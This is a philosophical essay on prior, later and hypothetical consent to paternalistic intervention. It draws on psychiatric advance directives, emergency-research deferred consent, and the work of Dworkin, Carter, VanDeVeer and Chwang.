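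Under German law, people can make binding decisions in advance to consent to treatment or refuse it. But they cannot instruct professionals to treat them by force under conditions they set themselves, because forced treatment has to meet the general legal criteria.

There is little evidence of what happens when someone uses such a directive. In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first case report, about a woman in London whom they call Jessica. She was in her fifties, had lived with bipolar disorder for decades, and had been hospitalised for it four times, once involuntarily. She was about to start a new job and wanted to be treated early enough to keep the job if she fell ill.

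Jessica first drafted the document with an independent facilitator, then met her psychiatrist, the facilitator and a family member to complete it. They postponed this when they noticed she was depressed. She still had the basic capacity to decide on future care, but she struggled to imagine recovering. After her mood lifted, they finished the document, and a consultant psychiatrist added an assessment of her capacity.

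Jessica listed her signs of mania to help staff recognise the trigger. They included spending a lot of money, not sleeping and inviting random people into her life. She wrote that she needed to be in hospital when she was "psychotically manic". The document also covered how staff could tell she had lost capacity and what might happen if they did not admit her. She preferred a sedative and a higher dose of her usual antipsychotic. She warned against another drug, olanzapine, because it makes her gain weight and she knew she would stop taking it when manic. She refused electroconvulsive therapy altogether.

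Jessica could revise all this while she was well, but she wanted staff to hold her to it when she was ill. English law did not support self-binding, so her document was a request for compulsory care that staff were not legally obliged to follow. Two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, had to agree that detention was necessary and lawful. They could use the document to help them judge whether the trigger had occurred.

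At the start of her relapse, Jessica still endorsed the plan. As her symptoms grew worse, she rejected it, arguing that she had written it while depressed and that staff should follow her present wishes. Her argument was plausible because depression had interrupted the drafting. But the document included her own statement that she was thinking clearly again, along with the psychiatrist's assessment, and the clinicians had little difficulty answering her objection. They detained her, and almost a year later she still wanted professionals to follow the wishes she had expressed when well.

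Jessica dealt with at least 13 health professionals on her way into hospital, and only two recorded using the document. Both were psychiatrists from a team whose members had taken part in the research project. Stephenson and colleagues also chose her case partly because it illustrated self-binding clearly, so it is evidence that a directive can work, but hardly any evidence of how often one will.

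### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

The law in England and Wales has since changed, but it does not follow the Dutch model. *Help and information for patients*, the part of the Mental Health Act 2025 that covers advance planning, introduces the *advance choice document*. In it, a person who has capacity writes down her decisions, wishes or feelings about admission, detention or treatment for a mental disorder, for use if she later lacks capacity. Health bodies must arrange information and help, and must bear in mind the particular benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital.

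NHS Providers explains that clinicians will have to "have regard" to the document and give a reason if they decide not to follow it. A patient can presumably use one to ask for treatment over her own later refusal, as Jessica did, but the clinicians can still say no. Local Government Lawyer's *Law Society calls for code of practice for Mental Health Act 2025* reports that the Act became law in December 2025 and that the government will phase it in over the next decade. The provisions on these documents did not take effect immediately. *The Mental Health Act 2025*, a guide by the law firm Hempsons, expected most of the remaining changes to take about two years, because staff need retraining and a new code of practice.

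One NHS trust in south London began offering advance choice documents before it was required to. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*, report that patients there had made 77 with trained facilitators. Patients and staff found the process empowering, but staff said they had too little time, and patients doubted that anyone would consult or honour the documents in a crisis. Jessica's experience suggests that they had reason to. Namasaba and colleagues also cite reviews in which such documents reduced detentions by up to a quarter. That is encouraging for advance planning in general, but fewer detentions are an odd measure of success for self-binding, whose purpose is to get the person admitted.

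### What people with bipolar disorder say about self-binding

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list of about 20,000 people in 2017. Respondents were asked whether a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, and were told that the writer of such a statement wants others to respect her care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 13% were neutral and 10% were against.

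Survey respondents then explained their views in writing, and the researchers studied 565 of the answers. Of these respondents, 82% were in favour, and 89% of the supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13% of supporters mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One respondent, who had already given staff permission to detain them, wrote: "It gives back the power to me."

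Of the 65 people who explained why they opposed the idea, half had practical worries, for example that the plan would be out of date. Two-fifths thought that what they want when unwell is still valid, and the same proportion objected on grounds such as human rights or self-respect. One of them enjoyed being manic and described it as a happy, productive state in which life moves forward.

The 77% figure is uncertain for several reasons. Only about one in eighteen people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those interested in advance planning were probably more likely to do so. Most who gave reasons were white British, female and well educated. The question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It also left out any mention of force, so we cannot infer how many respondents would sign an instruction for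 their own detention.

But over a third of those who gave reasons for supporting self-binding had been through compulsory detention, compared with a quarter of those who gave reasons against it, so the supporters were not simply naive about compulsion. In the first analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) also found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services.

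Gergel and colleagues use their results to argue against the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which wants to abolish involuntary treatment and rejects the assessment of mental capacity as discriminatory. But the committee also supports a right to plan ahead, which some people want to use to arrange their own involuntary treatment. This is a good reason to let people write directives, but it doesn't justify treating a patient who has not written one as if she had, because that would mean inferring her consent from other people's answers.

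### Acting early and waiting for incapacity

Most defenders of psychiatric directives can avoid Mill's objection by making them capacity-sensitive. When a patient has lost the capacity to decide, her refusal temporarily lacks the authority of a capable patient's, so nobody has to show that she could sign that authority away. But if doctors may sometimes treat incapable patients for their own good, it is less clear what her earlier consent adds. Jessica's document suggests that it can add information about the patient. It told staff which harms she most wanted to avoid and which drug she would stop taking, and they could not have worked these out from a general idea of what is good for patients.

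A harder problem arises because people write directives partly to get treatment early. Scholten and colleagues list early intervention among the advantages of directives, because patients with the first signs of an episode often do not yet meet the legal criteria for involuntary admission. They also report that it can be hard to tell whether such a patient has lost capacity. If staff wait until they are sure, they may be too late to prevent the damage, but if they act sooner, they may be forcing treatment on someone who still has the capacity to refuse it.

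Gergel and colleagues reply that most respondents described a clear shift in their thinking when they became ill, and that only twelve worried that staff might apply a directive before capacity was definitely impaired. That is reassuring, but a shift that is obvious to a patient in hindsight may not be obvious to a doctor who has just met her. This is why Jessica's document included her own description of what she is like without capacity.

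Some writers would accept the capacity-insensitive version. Of the 50 articles in Stephenson and colleagues' 2023 review, three argued that a person's earlier competent request can justify the coercion, and one author defended irrevocable directives as protection against weakness of will. Dworkin's tempted man needs something like an irrevocable directive, because one that lapsed whenever he was able to decide would not protect him from temptation. But defenders of such directives have to explain why a capable person's earlier decision should outrank her later one. This question also arises, in a different form, with directives about dementia.

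### Deciding without having been there

Mill gave another reason for distrusting commitments about the distant future. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, he says that we should presume people to be good judges of their own interests when they judge from actual, and especially present, experience, but not when they decide before having the experience and cannot reverse the decision after learning from experience that it was a mistake. Carter (1974), in her thesis *A justification of paternalism*, similarly held that consent is enough to justify paternalism unless it results from missing information or a logical error.

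People who write psychiatric directives are often better placed than this objection suggests. Jessica had been manic several times and knew what she did in that state and what she lost by it, whereas Odysseus had never heard the Sirens and had to rely on a warning. Mill's condition can even support her plan, because experience taught her to make it. It supports other parts of her document less well. For example, she refused electroconvulsive therapy, which she had never had, because a relative had received it and she did not like the idea.

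In their review, Stephenson and colleagues recommend that anyone who drafts a directive should first learn the risks and benefits of the alternatives and be told plainly that staff may override what she says in a crisis. With this information, she still can't know what forced treatment will be like for her, but surgical patients don't know exactly what an operation will be like either, and we don't usually think this invalidates their consent.

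### Pressure at the time of signing

A patient may agree to a directive because her family is tired of her episodes, or because her psychiatrist controls other things she needs. Scholten and colleagues report that patients, relatives and professionals in their studies raised undue influence as a practical concern. One respondent to the Bipolar UK survey described a controlling family and found the thought of a permanent commitment daunting. The respondent who enjoyed mania expected a psychiatrist to press for advance agreement to treat it and not to listen to the reasons against.

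A capacity check does not solve this problem, because a person can understand a document and still sign it under pressure. Scholten and colleagues suggest including a trusted relative or a neutral person, such as a peer support worker, in the drafting. The neutral person seems the better choice, since relatives may be the ones applying the pressure. Jessica had an independent facilitator and several weeks to think and talk to friends, and she said she felt she owned the process. It probably also helped that she was in good health, educated and used to holding her own in meetings.

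### Blank cheques and unforeseen events

If Ruth tells Daniel only to "look after me tonight", he has her prior consent to something, but it is hard to say what. He might think it covers taking her keys, hiding the wine or sending her to bed at ten. The less specific her consent, the more he has to decide for himself, and the less he can claim that she chose what he did. Dworkin concedes that his social insurance policy is a "more-or-less blank check". He contrasts it with the case of voters who ask their representatives to raise taxes to stop inflation. They may resent the smaller pay cheques later, but they asked for that particular measure.

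General consent is sometimes what a person wants to give. Ruth may trust Daniel's judgment and authorise him to decide for her if she gets drunk, without agreeing to any particular decision. If he then decides that she should go to bed at ten, he can truthfully say that she left the decision to him, but not that she agreed to that bedtime.

The Dutch requirements to specify circumstances, treatment and a maximum duration rule out open-ended consent, but a detailed instruction is more likely to go wrong when something unexpected happens. Suppose the ship springs a leak while Odysseus is tied to the mast. His crew should untie him, even though he told them to refuse any order to release him. He meant to protect himself against his own enchantment and said nothing about drowning. But to reach this conclusion, the crew must ask what he would have said about a leak if he had thought of one, which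 is a question about hypothetical consent.

Defenders of prior consent can reply that this takes far less imagination than asking what a fully rational Odysseus would want. The crew add one fact to the situation, leave his character unchanged, and have his actual order as evidence of what he was trying to achieve. Still, they are interpreting him, and an intervener who interprets freely enough can find an exception whenever the directive is inconvenient. Scholten and colleagues found that professionals in Germany worried most about losing therapeutic flexibility, and suggest that this may be because German law does not let them override a psychiatric advance directive for the patient's own good. Dutch and British professionals sometimes can, which leaves them more room to deal with surprises but makes the directive less binding.

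People can reduce the problem by revising a directive after each episode, when they know more about what it left out. Jessica had asked for hospital treatment but had not said enough about how staff should assess her at home. The number of people who came into her house frightened her, and she worried about how the police would affect her children. She kept the request for involuntary treatment and asked to add that staff should call the police only if necessary.

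## What the person accepts afterwards

Almost a year after her relapse, Jessica still stood by her plan, so the clinicians who detained her had her agreement beforehand and her support afterwards. Most people who restrain someone for her own good have no such plan to follow. If they don't know what she would have agreed to either, they can only hope she will accept what they did.

Parents are often in this position, and Dworkin introduced the idea of later consent while writing about them. He held that parents may restrict their children, and sometimes have a duty to, because children lack some of the capacities needed for fully rational decisions. For example, children find it very hard to put off a pleasure for long, and some of the harms they risk are permanent. This reason alone would let parents do whatever they judged best, so Dworkin added a moral limit, the idea that the child will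 eventually see that his parents were right. He called this *future-oriented consent*, which concerns what the child "will come to welcome" rather than what he welcomes now.

On this view, parents may intervene because their child is immature, but only in ways they can expect the child to agree with later. A father who makes his daughter brush her teeth can be confident that she will agree with him when she is twenty. He has much less reason to be confident if he makes her practise the violin for four hours a day because he once hoped to be a violinist himself.

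As Chwang remarks, Dworkin never developed his idea that parents are making a wager, so it is unclear how to judge parents who lose. The father with the violin may have acted wrongly, or he may have made a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Dworkin also applied the idea only to children.

### Carter's conditions

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extends the test of later consent to adults. She treats paternalism as a problem about rights, because coercing someone for her own good seems to violate her right to non-interference. But people can give up, or *alienate*, a right by consenting. Carter bases her condition for justified paternalism on actual consent of this kind.

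VanDeVeer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her list of the ways a person can consent. In slightly simpler words, one of these must be true:

1. Before the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
2. After the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
3. After the interference, the person is disposed to consent to it, either on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information.

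Carter excludes consent that the intervener produces by brainwashing the person or withholding information. According to Phipps-Morgan, Carter also suggests that an intervener who must predict later consent should consider, among other things, whether the act fits the person's permanent aims and preferences.

Suppose Daniel kept Ruth's keys without any instructions from her. If she tells him at breakfast that she accepts what he did, she has explicitly consented. If neither of them mentions it, but she would say the same if he asked, she is disposed to consent on request. If she is annoyed because she remembers drinking only two glasses of wine, but would accept what he did if he showed her the three empty bottles, she is disposed to consent when given relevant information.

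Being disposed to consent if asked is close to actually consenting. Ruth has already made up her mind but hasn't told anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires words or other behaviour, or only the right state of mind. If a state of mind is enough, Ruth has already consented.

The disposition to consent on receiving information is different, because the annoyed Ruth does not accept what Daniel did, but would if she knew about the bottles. If Daniel throws them out before she comes downstairs and never mentions them, she may always resent him, and Carter's condition is still met. This is hypothetical consent, with "informed" as its idealising condition. In her 1974 thesis, Carter also counted a disposition to consent on the correction of a logical error. Dworkin's driver, whose calculations about seat belts were supposed to be inconsistent somewhere, might then count as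 consenting to the seat belt law while still objecting to it.

In a footnote, VanDeVeer suggests the label "Hypothetical Atemporal Consent" for views on which it matters only that a person would consent if certain conditions were satisfied, whether or not they ever are. The label nearly fits Carter's last clause, except that the clause requires the person to have the disposition after the interference, when she knows what it was like to go through it. But the timing makes little difference if the missing information is about bottles. If Ruth would accept the facts at breakfast, she would presumably have accepted them at midnight too, had she been sober enough to take them in.

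Carter could drop the clause and count only acceptance that people really give or already feel. Her theory would then rest on actual consent, as she says it does, but some harmless interventions would count as unjustified. For example, if someone pulls a man off Mill's bridge and the man runs away angry before anyone can explain, the rescue would be unjustified because he never learned that the bridge was unsafe.

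The choice matters because the main appeal of subsequent consent is that it is actual consent. Chwang revived the idea in 2009, after most philosophers had given it up. He hoped it could justify interventions such as emergency research without relying on paternalism or hypothetical consent, both of which he considers less reputable.

### Being glad and not minding

In his 1986 book, VanDeVeer imagines a gang that knocks a man out, making him miss his plane. The plane explodes, killing everyone on board, and the man is grateful that the gang stopped him. His gratitude does not mean that he consented to being hit.

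The hoodlums were not trying to help him, but suppose their motive had been paternalistic, and they had knocked him out because they thought he would find his holiday dull. He would still be glad that he was not on the plane, and he would still have good reason to call the police.

Chwang agrees that the man has not consented, but he argues that the critics confuse gratitude with consent. In her 1994 article *Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?*, for example, Tziporah Kasachkoff read Dworkin as defending later gratitude, though Dworkin never used the word "gratitude". To separate the two, Chwang describes a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river when neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. When the owner learns about the scorpion, she can be glad that the bag went into the river and still demand that the prankster pay for her soaked belongings.

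People can also consent to something without being glad of it. A man may agree to his friend's favourite restaurant only because he is afraid that if he insists on his own, he will lose the argument and eat alone. Chwang was similarly unenthusiastic in his own example of subsequent consent. A graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he did not mind and said so.

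Chwang concludes that consent, whether before or after the act, is essentially connected to an attitude of *not minding*. The person considers what the other has done or will do, and gives up the right to press charges or demand compensation. She may still wish the other person had not done it. Someone who has never thought about the act has no attitude toward it, which is different from not minding. Chwang wonders whether consent after the act is simply forgiveness. He suspects that you cannot forgive your brother for betraying you while taking him to court over it, but he does not hold this view strongly.

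This answers the case of the hoodlums, but it also changes the test. Dworkin wrote of what a child will welcome, and Chwang notes that Carter linked consent to approval. At thirty, the violinist's daughter may hold nothing against her father and still think that the four hours a day were a foolish waste of her childhood. Her father would then lose Dworkin's wager but have her subsequent consent in Chwang's sense, and that consent would not show whether the lessons did her any good.

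Giving up compensation does not seem to be enough for consent either. Ruth could tell Daniel at six that she will be furious if he touches her keys, but that she won't ask him to pay for her taxi. She would then be giving up a claim while refusing permission. Chwang could answer that Ruth minds, since she would be furious. But he explains not minding only as giving up the claim, so he would have to add something to that explanation.

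### Consenting to something that has already happened

Many people's first objection to subsequent consent is that it makes no sense. Peter Gardner, writing about education in 1983, pointed out that consenting resembles giving permission, which concerns the present or the future. VanDeVeer sharpened the objection using Carter's own vocabulary, arguing that someone who can give up a right still has it until she does. Ruth therefore still had her right to the keys when Daniel infringed it at midnight. VanDeVeer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how anything she says at breakfast could change that, and asked whether Carter's view required causes that work backwards in time.

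Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about not minding something that has already happened. He is right, as the case of the graduate student's dissertation shows, but VanDeVeer was asking what effect that attitude can have once the act is over.

Kasachkoff argues that later approval cannot do what consent does. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) reports her example of a thief whose victim later approves of the theft. The victim's approval cannot turn the theft into a loan. Consent permits an act, or at least removes an obstacle to it, and the thief has already acted by the time the victim approves.

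Gunderson, who asked whether future generations could consent to genetic changes made now, also argues that people claim rights to keep others from intruding on them, including others who mean well. A right would protect them very little if their later consent could cancel it. When Ruth says that the keys are hers, Daniel could always answer that she will have dropped her complaint by breakfast. Even if he turned out to be right, she would have had no control over her keys at the only time she needed it.

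Chwang considers a related objection, that consent can grant someone a power in the future but not in the past. He compares later consent with a bank loan. A borrower can get the money today because he will repay it later with interest, and nobody finds this puzzling. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bank acts on the borrower's promise and its own expectations, both of which exist today. If he loses his job and never repays the money, he has wronged the bank, but it does not follow that the bank had no right to lend to him. Expectations about the future can give people good reasons to act now, but the loan does not show that a later event can supply an earlier permission.

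Subsequent consent can still change what happens next. Once Ruth accepts what Daniel did, he no longer owes her an apology or the price of a taxi. Likewise, if the victim of the theft tells the thief to keep what he took, it becomes the thief's property from then on. But Ruth can only give up a complaint she already has, whereas valid prior consent would have kept the complaint from arising. Chwang's general strategy is to show that every objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent, but this one applies only to later consent.

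### The lightning objection

VanDeVeer objected that lightning or a car might kill a person before she can consent. If an intervention is permissible because the person later consents, he argued, then its morality depends on chance, which is a strange basis for a justification.

Chwang answers that we can judge an act either by what actually happens or by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose someone saves a drowning child who grows up to be the next Hitler. A utilitarian would call the rescue wrong by the first standard and right by the second. Chwang does not choose between the standards, but he insists that we apply the same one to prior and subsequent consent. His example for prior consent is a surgeon deceived by meddlers about tomorrow's patient.

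| Standard | Prior consent | Later consent |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | The surgeon operates without consent, because the patient really refused | The intervener never gets consent, because lightning kills the person |
| What the agent can reasonably expect | The surgeon is justified, because he had good evidence of consent | The intervener is justified, because he had good reason to expect consent |

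The objection seems strong only if we judge later consent by the first standard and prior consent by the second. Chwang admits that later consent may be riskier in practice, so he demands strong evidence before relying on it. But he thinks some later consent is easy to predict. The man on Mill's bridge, for instance, will almost certainly not mind that someone grabbed him.

This is a good answer to the objection as VanDeVeer put it, but it has a serious drawback. Chwang accepts that under the second standard, strictly speaking, consent itself gives nobody any power to act, because the justified expectation of consent is what justifies the intervention. Suppose Daniel has excellent reason to think that Ruth will accept what he did, but she dies of a stroke in her sleep before she can. On this standard he was justified, although she never accepted it. He had only a well-founded belief about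 how she would have reacted if she had lived, which is very hard to distinguish from the hypothetical consent that Chwang wanted to avoid.

An intervener who counts on later consent always relies on a forecast, even when it proves correct. Someone who relies on prior consent can end up in the same position, but only when something has gone wrong. Most surgeons' patients really have agreed, and the surgeons can ask them again.

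Predictions of later consent are a particular problem when the person is refusing. Douglas Husak, quoted by Phipps-Morgan, warns that a reasonable belief that someone will later consent does not guarantee respect for her autonomy, because she is free to choose what nobody could reasonably have expected. Phipps-Morgan adds that a person can tell us what she chooses now, which makes her present choice more certain than any prediction about her. An unconscious patient cannot tell us what she chooses, so this argument does not count against treating her.

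### Nostalgia

Gardner also worried that people remember the past as better than it was. A man whose teachers caned him may say that it never did him any harm, partly because he has forgotten what it was like. Gardner noticed too that some adults think children's suffering is unimportant, including what they suffered as children themselves. Either tendency makes it easier for someone to accept what others did to him years ago.

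Chwang calls this a weak objection, because the same mistakes can affect prior consent. People agree to future treatment without thinking about how unpleasant it will be, and they can take future pain too lightly, as they can past pain. If someone knows more at one time than at another, perhaps we should give more weight to what they say when they know more, whether before or after the event. Chwang sees no reason to think that later consent suffers more from these mistakes. Even if it did, he argues, we should discount later consent only in the cases where they occur.

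His comparison works well for memory, but people also have a reason to accept past events that does not apply to future ones. Ruth can keep her keys by saying no at six o'clock, but objecting at breakfast will not bring back the evening and may end a friendship. She may decide to forget about it just to have breakfast in peace.

On Chwang's account this is valid consent, since Ruth has considered the matter and given up her complaint. But it is poor evidence that Daniel judged the situation correctly. If she would have made peace with him whether she had drunk three bottles or two glasses, her acceptance doesn't show that she was too drunk to drive. She may also change her mind again next week. Kasachkoff asked how many such changes a defender of later consent would allow, and Chwang thinks the same question arises for prior consent.

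### Don Juan

The most serious objection concerns a Don Juan who has sex with women despite their refusal because he has good reason to believe they will change their attitude afterwards. If later consent could make an act permissible, it would seem to permit this rape.

Chwang replies that readers are probably picturing women who are pleased afterwards, and that gratitude is not consent. He also thinks that Don Juan was arguably permitted to proceed if the woman never wanted or welcomed the encounter, even in retrospect, but does not mind that it happened. This is hard to believe. A woman may decide not to press charges for many reasons, and none of them would mean that Don Juan had been entitled to ignore her when she said no.

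Chwang's other reply is much better. Suppose a woman agreed yesterday to have sex with Don Juan today, and now refuses. If he goes ahead, he rapes her, yet nobody concludes that prior consent never counts. Chwang infers that sex has special rules, under which a present refusal outweighs consent given at another time. By contrast, if you agree to sell someone your Beatles albums tomorrow for $50 and then change your mind, you may be allowed to back out, but your change of mind does not deserve the same protection as a refusal of sex.

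The example does show that a refusal can defeat both kinds of consent. But we do not need special rules about sex to explain why yesterday's agreement fails, because it was only a permission and her refusal withdraws it.

Prior consent might justify overriding a later refusal only if it is self-binding, like Odysseus's order to his crew. Later consent cannot be self-binding, because it comes after the intervention. Ruth may say at breakfast that Daniel was right to ignore her, but nobody had told him to when he did it. On Chwang's comparison, later consent is therefore like ordinary permission, which cannot justify overriding a present refusal. Later consent is more likely to justify an intervention when nobody has refused, as when a patient arrives unconscious.

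### Deferred consent in emergency research

Chwang gives emergency medical research as an example of a practice that later consent might justify. Suppose researchers want to compare two treatments for cardiac arrest. The patients are unconscious, treatment has to begin within minutes, and there may be no relative to ask. Under *deferred consent*, the researchers enrol a patient immediately and ask for consent later, either from her once she has recovered enough to decide or from a relative or other representative.

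The European Union's 2014 regulation on clinical trials allows this under strict conditions. Among other things, the trial must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, the investigator must not know of any earlier objection from her, and the researchers must seek consent without undue delay. If she then says no, she can object to the use of the data they have already collected.

When the patient wakes up, the researchers are asking her two questions. One is whether they may go on treating her, following her progress and using her data. Her answer is ordinary consent, because these things have not happened yet and she can stop them. The other is whether she accepts that they enrolled her while she was unconscious. If the experiment was a single injection in the ambulance, she can no longer refuse it and can only decide whether to hold it against them.

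The word "deferred" obscures this difference because it suggests that the researchers had her consent all along and were merely late in collecting it. American rules make the lack of consent clearer. Since 1996 they have allowed some emergency research as an exception to informed consent. They require researchers to consult the communities that their patients will come from, but do not count this consultation as any individual's consent.

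Research also differs from ordinary emergency care in its purpose. Doctors who give an unconscious woman blood are trying to save her. Researchers who randomly assign her to one of two treatments may be trying to save her too, but they also want to learn something that will help other people. She might be happy with her care and still object to being made part of an experiment. The researchers therefore need to ask her about the experiment, not just whether she is glad to be alive.

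The problem in VanDeVeer's lightning example arises in practice in these trials. Many patients with cardiac arrest die, so nobody can ask them what they think. Survivors can answer, but they have more to be pleased about, and a high acceptance rate among them does not show that those who died would have accepted too. A relative can speak for a patient who has died, but he can only say what he thinks she would have wanted.

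### Stone's "thank you" theory

The psychiatrist Alan Stone used a similar idea to defend involuntary treatment. In the 1970s, American courts and legislatures were increasingly restricting psychiatric detention to people who were dangerous. Stone thought psychiatrists should not be asked to judge dangerousness, because they were better at treating illness than at predicting violence. In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), he proposed that hospitals detain people to treat them, under conditions that would lead a patient to say thank you once she had recovered.

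He set five conditions. Doctors must be able to reliably diagnose a severe mental illness. Without treatment, the patient must be likely to suffer major distress in the near future. Treatment must be available. The illness must have impaired her ability to decide whether to accept it. Finally, the treatment must be one that a reasonable person in her place would accept.

None of these conditions depends on what the patient says afterwards. If she recovers and never thanks anyone, the theory still counts her detention as justified, provided that the conditions held at the time. Her gratitude is a prediction, and the justification comes from her incapacity and from what a reasonable person would accept. The theory therefore relies on the hypothetical consent of a reasonable person, whether or not this patient would agree. A patient with unusual values could meet all five conditions and still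 have good reason to be angry about her detention.

The name also refers to gratitude, which Chwang distinguished from consent. A recovered patient can be glad that the medication worked and still want to sue the hospital over how its staff held her down, just as the owner of the bag can be glad about the scorpion and still bill the prankster. Jessica kept her request for involuntary treatment but wanted to limit the use of the police, which asking her only whether she was grateful would not have revealed.

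Researchers have asked former patients whether they are grateful. Whatever most of them say, under Stone's theory a hospital also may not detain a patient for her own good unless it can treat her, because a hospital that locks her up and does nothing for her has no reason to expect thanks.

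## Which judgment counts when a person changes their mind

Suppose a hospital that follows Stone's theory admits a woman in March over her protests. In June she thanks the staff, and in December she decides that the hospital had no right to keep her. Whether it acted on her own terms depends on which of these three judgments we follow.

The same problem arises whenever the three tests disagree. Prior consent depends on what Ruth thought at six o'clock, subsequent consent on what she will think at breakfast, and hypothetical consent on what she would think if she were sober. None of them depends on what she thinks now, as she stands in Daniel's hall demanding her keys. When Daniel chooses a test, he chooses which of her judgments has authority, and he needs a better reason for his choice than that it gives the answer he wants.

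### The latest judgment before the act

Kasachkoff asks how many changes of mind to allow. If there is no limit, nobody can settle whether an intervention was justified until the person has died. People can also go back and forth before an intervention, so defenders of prior consent need a rule for which judgment counts too.

The simplest rule is to follow the last thing the person said before the act. Chwang has three objections to it. The first, a technical one, is that a very fast speaker could say yes one second before the act, no half a second before, yes a quarter of a second before, and so on, so that there is no last answer, though no real person can do this. The second, which is more serious, is that someone may have said no yesterday while sober and say yes now while drunk. The third is that a defender of later consent could propose a matching rule, which is to follow the first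 thing the person says after the act. But unlike her latest answer before the act, Ruth's first answer afterwards comes too late for Daniel to use in deciding whether to act.

*Fickle consent* (Dougherty 2013) repairs the rule by counting a present refusal only if it is "well-formed", meaning that the person refuses in a suitable state of mind. In Dougherty's example, Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear, then loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and then regains it. Dougherty thinks that the friend still must not pierce the ear. Alfred agreed before and will approve later, but he is refusing now, and his refusal is well-formed. Ruth's drunken demand is not. The repaired rule gives sensible answers in both cases, but Daniel can no longer apply it by timing alone, because he has to judge Ruth's state of mind.

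### The most voluntary judgment

Chwang reports that Joel Feinberg thought a person's most voluntary decision should count. If two decisions are equally voluntary, perhaps the earlier one should prevail. On this rule, what Ruth says at six o'clock or at breakfast outranks what she says at midnight. If she is equally sober at six and at breakfast but gives different answers, her answer at six prevails because it came first.

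But voluntariness comes in degrees, and a slight difference shouldn't decide which judgment counts. Suppose Ruth has drunk nothing, but at midnight she is a little more tired than she was at six. Her earlier decision was slightly more voluntary, but that doesn't entitle Daniel to keep her keys. The tie-breaker would also wrongly let Alfred's friend pierce his ear if Alfred was as calm when he refused as when he agreed. Feinberg's idea works better as a threshold than as a ranking. Once a person is choosing voluntarily enough, her new decision replaces the old one, even if she was calmer when she made the old one.

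Chwang's own hard case is also a problem for the threshold version. He imagines a creature that is confused for its whole life except for five lucid minutes. It usually likes to wear its red hat, but during those five minutes it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders you never to let it wear the hat again. Then the confusion returns and it reaches for the hat.

Under Feinberg's rule, you should take the hat away, but Chwang has no strong intuition about what to do. We usually trust people's clear-headed decisions partly because they have had years of clear thinking to work out what they care about. The creature has had five minutes of clear thinking, which may be enough to notice that a hat looks silly but not to learn how much it would miss wearing one.

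### An earlier judgment that rules out later ones

Gerald Dworkin's rule for Odysseus is that others may ignore a change of mind he asked them to guard against. The rule also works well for Alfred's case, because Alfred never told his friend to ignore him if he lost his nerve.

The rule is harder to accept when the later person is fully capable. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a fortune. He expects to become more conservative as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the fortune to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. He tells her to regard the man who begs as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke it.

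Under Dworkin's rule, the wife should refuse, since her husband foresaw this request. But he has only grown older and changed his mind; he is not drunk or enchanted. He might also tell everyone to ignore the foolish instructions he gave when he was young. The younger and older man would then each have ruled out the other's judgment, and the rule could favour the younger only because he spoke first. Parfit suggests that the wife may feel committed to two different people. Sun agrees that her conflict is real and argues that the young man lacked full authority to bind the older one.

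### Weighing past, present and future selves

All these rules pick one winner. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes a different approach in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is about how to make decisions when your values have changed or are going to change, as when someone decides whether to become a parent. He proposes that you should take a weighted average of how much your past, present and future selves value each option. For three selves, the value of an option is

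*V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃*,

where each *u* is the value that one self gives the option, each *w* is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose keeping the keys, rather than giving them back, scores +5 for Ruth at six o'clock, −8 for Ruth at midnight and +4 for Ruth at breakfast. With equal weights, the average is about +0.3, so Daniel should keep them. If Ruth at midnight gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the weighted average is −1.75, so he should give them back.

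Pettigrew leaves people much freedom to choose their own weights. But his theory is about a person making her own decision, whereas Daniel would be choosing Ruth's weights for her, and the example shows that he could get either answer. He would also have to guess how strongly she will feel in the morning and compare that with how strongly she felt at six. Dougherty similarly doubts that any well-defined formula exists for combining all of someone's past and present consents and refusals into an "overall consent". Even if one did, people could not easily calculate the result, so nobody could predict what others would take them to have permitted. Weighing her selves may help Ruth decide what instructions to give, but it does not show why Daniel may weigh them for her.

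### Precedent autonomy and Margo

Philosophers have argued about these rules most in cases of dementia, where a person's later judgment may permanently replace her earlier one. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin (1986) asks why we ever respect choices we think are bad for the person who makes them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If this were the only reason, instructions about dementia would have little authority, since the people who write them have never experienced it. But we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking when they would prefer not to. He concludes that autonomy matters mainly because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions.

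In his view, someone with serious dementia can no longer do this. We may still have reason to do what she wants, to please her or avoid upsetting her, but respect for her autonomy doesn't require it. What she decided about her dementia while she was competent still has authority, because it concerned the shape of her whole life. He calls this *precedent autonomy*.

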